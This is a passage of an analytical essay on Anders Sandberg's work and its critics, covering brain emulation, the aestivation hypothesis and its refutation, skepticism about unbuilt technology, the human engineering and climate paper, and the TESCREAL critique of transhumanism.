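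The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum goes further in *Everything and More* (2022), arguing that a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, is not enough to reproduce a mind. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons behave, and can silence a whole circuit or alter its rhythm. A drug can make someone calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore lack the person's temperament.

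Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two unattractive options. They can say that the functions that make up a mind lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below, but then they need much more data. Or they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, defended by the philosopher Ned Block, that experience requires the particular machinery of a living brain, which would mean that a software copy feels nothing.

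One of Block's arguments relies on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can report three or four letters from any row that the experimenter points to afterwards, but no more than three or four in total. They seem to have experienced all 12. Block argues that if being conscious of a letter simply meant being able to report it, they should have been able to report them all. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few serious theories available, not that it is true. Under two of its rivals, software could be conscious.

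The point about brain chemistry is right, but Sandberg and Bostrom had already made it in the roadmap. Their level 5 includes the state of such chemical signals, level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters, and they call modelling all these interactions "probably crucial". The difficulty of including this chemistry is still a valid criticism. Level 6 needs ten million times as many calculations as level 4, and ordinary electron microscopy reveals little of the chemistry. Even level 6 is far less detailed than the molecule-for-molecule copy that Mandelbaum warns may be necessary.

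Mandelbaum also argues that uploads without feelings would have no desires, and would do nothing useful unless someone gave them goals. This argument is less persuasive, because an emulation that reproduced the brain's internal processes would send the same signals to its muscles as the original, and so would do the same work whether or not it felt anything. The biological theory therefore matters much more to someone who hopes to survive as an upload than to someone who wants to employ one. Sandberg and Bostrom left consciousness and personal identity out of their analysis. In a 2013 paper that Mandelbaum quotes, Sandberg wrote that he knew of no "convincing knock-down arguments" against emulation in the philosophy of mind. Mandelbaum agrees, but still thinks serious scepticism is justified.

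### Worms, flies and people

By late 2025, researchers had made much more progress on wiring than on anything else:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording of live activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half of the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
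| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospitals |

The biggest problem for the roadmap is that no one has fully emulated the roundworm C. elegans. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, and biologists had published the worm's neural wiring in 1986. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to emulate it since 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow scents or learn as a real one does. Newer models add simple sensing and a realistic zigzag movement.

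Zanichelli and colleagues say the models are held back by a lack of data, especially wiring and activity recorded from the same animal. Computing power is not the limit, since one modern graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. They also describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring, because some chemicals travel outside the synapses. The roadmap had noted that little was known about the electrical properties of the worm's neurons. But it still named computing power and money for scanning facilities as the most likely limits on large simulations, which was wrong at least for small animals.

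Results for the fly are more encouraging. A model built from its connectome got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, on behaviours such as feeding and grooming. (Philip Shiu, who led that work, also co-wrote the 2025 report and holds shares in Eon Systems, a company in the field.) But nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron showing its normal resting activity. The virtual flies that walk and fly most realistically mostly run on artificial neural networks trained to imitate real movements, so by the roadmap's definition they are simulations rather than emulations.

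The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Much of that drop is due to AI, as Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw when they wrote that powerful AI could speed up neuroscience. They also recommended emulation partly because people could measure how far away it was, which nobody could do for AI. AI arrived first, without anyone having to copy a brain. They had considered this possibility and expected it to remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation.

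Some researchers are still interested in emulation. A 2023 workshop at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, reconsidered it in light of recent AI, and Sandberg co-wrote the workshop's report. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks whether emulations could come soon enough to make the development of superintelligence safer. That looks unlikely if the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is right that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

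### Who used the roadmap

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is the clearest case of the roadmap's direct influence. It takes its definitions from the roadmap, measures progress from 2008 and thanks Sandberg and Ken Hayworth, a participant in the 2007 workshop. On a project page for the report, Sandberg calls it the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he has seen, though he is not a neutral judge because he contributed to it. The roadmap has also reached a wider public through Liu and Writer's animated video *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, which is based mainly on it.

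Bostrom used the roadmap's three steps in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where emulation is one of several routes to machines that far surpass human intelligence. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that emulations will arrive before other human-level AI, and works out what would happen to wages, cities and families if employers could copy their best workers. The roadmap cites Hanson's 1994 work on the economics of uploads to explain why emulation would matter, and in turn gave him a technical case that his premise was possible. Since AI arrived first, the future his book describes will probably not happen.

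The roadmap also collected earlier estimates of the brain's computing power, which ran from 10¹² to 10²⁸ calculations per second. Joseph Carlsmith drew on the roadmap in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and judged that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough to match what a human brain can do. That is far below most of the roadmap's levels because Carlsmith was estimating what a machine needs to perform tasks as well as a person, which it can do without reproducing how that person's neurons work.

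In "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014), Sandberg proposed a "principle of assuming the most", under which we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then deserve the care we owe a mouse, including protection from pain. We can follow the principle without first settling the dispute between Block and his opponents, because ignoring the mouse may cause real suffering if the biological theory is false, while being careful only wastes some effort if it is true.

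This gives emulations a stronger claim to moral consideration than most software has, because they would share the internal processes of a creature we already believe can suffer. The language model trained on a diary might also deserve consideration, but someone would have to argue for that on other grounds, however human it sounds. The principle is hardest to apply to the rough, incomplete models that researchers will build first. A fly model without resting activity is not much like a fly, and a faulty mouse emulation might suffer in ways that no real mouse does.

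## Do the criticisms of his speculative physics and transhumanism succeed?

Other researchers have found a serious mistake in one of Sandberg's best-known pieces of speculative physics. Some critics go further and reject all reasoning about technology that nobody has built, or the transhumanist values they see behind it.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that we see no aliens because they are asleep. Under this "aestivation hypothesis", named after animals' sleep through hot summers, old civilizations would have settled a large region of space and then shut down almost everything until the universe was colder.

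The reason to wait comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. The limit is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping enough information to undo each step, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors.

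Sandberg and his co-authors assumed that the heat would go into the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at about 3 K. At that temperature, one joule can power at most 3.5 × 10²² erasures. The radiation cools as the universe expands, and in roughly a trillion years it will reach a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The same joule will then power 10³⁰ times as many. On these figures, the energy in the Earth's mass, if used that late, could do more computing than all the energy in the observable universe could do today.

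By their own numbers, the full gain would be hard to achieve. A computer heats itself as it runs, so it can stay very cold only by running very slowly. They calculated three cases for a civilization that fills a supercluster of galaxies. The last column is 3 K divided by the working temperature.

| Working temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Gain over computing at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
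| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ watts, like a dim star | 10³³ years | 400,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ watts, like a large power station | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 300 million times |
| About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁵ watts | About 10¹³⁰ years | 10³⁰ times |

In the coldest case, the civilization has to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure. Some theories of particle physics also predict that ordinary matter decays, perhaps after 10³³ or 10³⁴ years. If these theories are right, only the first row is realistic, and waiting multiplies computation by 400,000 instead of 10³⁰, which would still be a good reason to wait.

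The hypothesis also requires nearly every civilization to cooperate, since a single one that stayed awake and spread would be visible. Sandberg and colleagues replied that the sleepers would leave machines behind to stop latecomers from using up resources. They also predicted that sleepers should try to prevent matter from drifting permanently out of reach, which astronomers can test by looking for places where something is reducing that loss. No civilization seems to be moving galaxies closer together, which they took as evidence against civilizations that want as much connected mass as possible.

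### Why the aliens need not wait

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel showed in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the reason for waiting rests on a mistake. Bennett is a pioneer of the physics of computation, Riedel is a physicist, and Hanson is an economist who had also criticised Sandberg's forecast of brain emulation.

Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. The entropy can go into any matter that is less disordered than its energy allows, although the hypothesis assumes that it must go into the background radiation. Physicists call the spare capacity in such matter negentropy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

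Take a hot block and a cold block. Heat flowing from one to the other can drive an engine, the engine can power the eraser, and the entropy from the erased bits can go into the cold block. This works until both blocks reach the same temperature. The greatest possible number of erasures is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the total entropy of the two blocks at the start and S_max is their total entropy at the end. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the formula, so a civilization that uses the blocks today loses nothing by not waiting.

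The universe is full of hot stars and cold dust, so it still has a great deal of negentropy. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up that matter's negentropy. At that point the original argument works, and the number of possible erasures rises as the background cools. Even then, the civilization could put off the wait by trapping some of the background radiation in a box and using it as one of the blocks. The cooling background therefore gives aliens an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as they can, which makes it harder to explain why we don't see them.

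This mistake is more damaging than a wrong number would be. Exploratory engineering gives only lower bounds, which still hold if a design is overlooked. But the aestivation hypothesis claims that aliens can do no better than wait, so one overlooked alternative is enough to refute it. Sandberg and his co-authors nearly noticed this. They wrote that an ordered store of something other than energy could be used for erasures, but presumed that making one takes work "unless it can be found naturally untapped". They also noted that the largest black holes are already far colder than the background. By their own formula, dumping heat into a black hole of a billion solar masses would give a gain of about 5 × 10¹⁶ today.

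Sandberg told the critics that they had summarised his argument fairly, and he and his co-authors answered their questions by email. That does not mean he accepted their conclusion, and the critics warn readers not to assume he endorsed their model. He does not seem to have published a reply. In their 2021 paper on physical limits to value, Sandberg and Manheim mention that civilizations will run out of "energy or negentropy", but they cite neither the hypothesis nor the refutation.

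The explicit physics in the 2017 paper gave the critics something definite to check, but the assumption that failed was not among the six that the paper lists. The critics had to infer it from the argument, and they had to build their own model because the paper was not detailed enough to specify one. Their correction came nearly two years after the original. Hanson is thanked in the 2017 paper for discussions, so talking to a knowledgeable colleague beforehand had not been enough to catch the error. By the time he announced the refutation in a blog post, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, he could link to at least 15 news articles about the hypothesis.

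The criticism doesn't undermine Sandberg's work on settling other galaxies, because that work doesn't depend on waiting. But longtermists can no longer use the 2017 paper's argument that the huge gain from waiting makes the future even more valuable, and therefore makes reducing existential risk now more urgent.

### Is it baseless to speculate about unbuilt technology?

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the same Stockholm institute as Sandberg, has made an argument that would rule out much of his work. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) transcribes it from a video about whether AI will soon be smarter than people. Hattiangadi says that those who expect this by 2030 assume machines will learn to build machines smarter than themselves. But nobody can say exactly which operations that would take, she argues, because anyone who knew would have built such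 a machine already. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern. She is criticizing a belief about AI that Sandberg shares with many others, not Sandberg himself.

Häggström replies that the argument would apply equally to every future technology, because the only fact it uses about smarter-than-human AI is that nobody has built it yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right, and Einstein and Szilard had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939. Häggström adds that people usually learn about new technology by trial and error, which doesn't help if the first serious error kills everyone.

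Häggström's reply succeeds against Hattiangadi's argument as she states it. She also assumes that people must understand a machine before they can build it, yet AI developers already train systems whose inner workings they can't fully explain. She could more easily defend the weaker claim that people who can't list the remaining steps shouldn't be confident about the date. That claim would count against Sandberg's views on self-improving AI and brain emulation, which rest on trends and judgment, more than against his exploratory engineering.

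The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had made a different complaint in *If and Then*, a 2007 essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. He argued that ethicists start by saying that *if* some technology became possible, *then* it would raise certain problems, but soon discuss those problems as if they had already arrived, which draws attention away from present ones. He was criticising a style of argument, not Sandberg in particular. Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who later wrote with Sandberg, replied in 2008 that ethicists should choose their subjects by how much they matter, not by how near or likely they are.

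### Shorter people and the climate

Nordmann's complaint seems made for the paper that brought Sandberg the most public anger. Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012), in *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, asked whether people might change their own biology to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. They offered four main examples:

- a skin patch, like a nicotine patch, that makes the wearer mildly intolerant of red meat
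- choosing embryos or using hormone treatments so that children grow up shorter
- improving people's thinking ability, partly because better-educated women tend to have fewer children
- drugs that make people more altruistic and empathetic

Liao and his co-authors argued only that such ideas deserve consideration, not that anyone should adopt them. Participation would be voluntary, perhaps rewarded with tax breaks. They thought this might be less risky than altering the whole planet with space mirrors, and might also give people more freedom. Under a cap on each family's emissions, for example, parents could choose between two larger children and three smaller ones.

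Within hours of The Atlantic's interview with Matthew Liao about the paper, people were sending him "a torrent of outrage and abuse" (Hickman 2012, *Bioengineer Humans to Tackle Climate Change, Say Philosophers*). The environmentalist Bill McKibben called the proposals the worst climate solutions of all time, and others called the authors Nazis. The writer Mark Lynas took the paper for an early April Fool's joke (Grist, *Can we cope with climate change by genetically engineering people*).

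Sandberg's defence appears in Slate's *What if genetic engineering could stop climate change* (2012). He admitted that while writing he had felt he was "to some extent trolling". He said philosophers often argue as strongly as they can for ideas they do not believe in, and "test them to destruction" to see what they can learn.

That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper leaves out the test most likely to destroy its most famous idea. Liao and colleagues calculate that if Americans were 15 cm shorter, they would weigh 23% to 25% less and need 15% to 18% less energy from food. They do not work out what this would do to emissions. Food accounts for roughly a quarter of the world's emissions, so if everyone on Earth ate that much less, the total would fall by about 4%, plus a little for lighter passengers and smaller clothes. The paper itself cites an estimate that the world needs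 to cut carbon emissions by at least 70%. And because today's adults would stay the same height, even the 4% would take most of a lifetime to arrive. (Their figures for weight also look high. They assume that weight rises with the cube of height, but among adults it rises more nearly with the square, which would give 16% to 18%.)

Oddly, Sandberg did not compare orders of magnitude here, though he often settles questions that way. The meat patch does better on the same test, because it could work within months and the paper attributes 18% of emissions to livestock.

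*On the Limited Appeal of Human Engineering as a Response to Climate Change*, a 2014 reply in the journal Bioethica Forum, criticizes the same proposal on different grounds, arguing that every method of making people shorter seems to have highly undesirable consequences. Liao and his co-authors had mentioned some of the risks, such as early puberty and gallstones, and answered that climate change is dangerous too. But that answer works only if the treatment would make a real difference to the climate.

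They also saw that poor people might be unable to refuse a payment for having shorter children. They suggested withholding the incentive from anyone who would end up disablingly short, but this would not protect a poor family of average height that needs the money.

Nordmann's complaint about method mostly fails here, because Sandberg and his co-authors never treat their hypothetical premise as a fact. Nordmann's worry about wasted attention is fairer. They argue that outlandish ideas deserve attention because people once ridiculed germ theory, the telephone and flying machines, but people have also ridiculed many bad ideas.

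### Transhumanism and eugenics

In 2012, some angry readers accused Sandberg and his co-authors of promoting eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader version of this charge. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman AI will transform the world), cosmism (a vision of humanity spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

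Gebru and Torres argue that the values driving the race to build human-level AI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of those eugenicists remain widespread in the movement behind this race, and that the movement uses the language of safety to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

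They make this charge against a movement, so applying it to Sandberg requires further argument. The essayist Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted them all. That is a good defence of an effective altruist who has no interest in transhumanism, but it helps Sandberg less because he is a transhumanist and former Extropian. Brennan's other main point, about the movement's wild thought experiments, helps him more. Torres finds them sinister, but moral philosophers of every kind use such experiments, and Brennan sees little evidence that anyone has carried out the movement's.

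In a conversation with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres also conceded that transhumanists vary widely in their politics and that altering embryos to prevent terrible diseases might sometimes be permissible. Torres's main worry was that this could lead to enhancement, where somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements.

*Human Engineering and Climate Change* gives that worry some support. It reports that American women with low cognitive ability are more likely to have children before they are 18, and suggests cognitive enhancement as a way to lower birth rates. Eugenicists also linked intelligence to birth rates, but they wanted to stop particular people from having children, while Liao, Sandberg and Roache would offer people a treatment they could refuse.

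Cook reported on the bioethics site BioEdge that Sandberg responded to the eugenics label at the time by saying he and his co-authors were "fairly typical liberal academics thinking about the world". This describes their politics but doesn't address the argument. He had given a much better answer in a 2001 essay on morphological freedom, a person's right to alter their own body or leave it as it is. He argued that the right to change yourself goes together with the right to stop others from changing you, and that this freedom protects people against governments and institutions imposing their idea of a good body. A disabled person, for example, could refuse a cure. Anyone who holds this view has to reject the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century.

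Morphological freedom is a much weaker defence when the changes are made to children. An embryo cannot consent to being selected for short height, and a child who takes growth-limiting hormones has probably not made a free choice. The 2012 paper appeals to parents' rights here, and acknowledges that not everyone will accept this. Gebru and Torres can also point out that free choices may still lead to discrimination. If tall people have better careers, as the paper says, most parents who can choose will choose tall children, and short people may be worse off even if nobody is coerced.

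None of this shows that Sandberg's calculations are wrong, since a calculation can be correct wherever the ideas behind it came from. His transhumanism matters more to his choice of what to calculate. The aestivation paper uses the amount of computation as a measure of how much value a civilization can create, which seems natural to someone who expects minds to run on computers. Torres makes a similar point about existential risk, which Bostrom originally tied to the loss of a posthuman future. Someone who sees nothing wrong with humanity staying as it is can still fear extinction and use Sandberg's work on flawed safety reports or the unilateralist's curse, but has no reason to count a long, happy and purely human future as a catastrophe.
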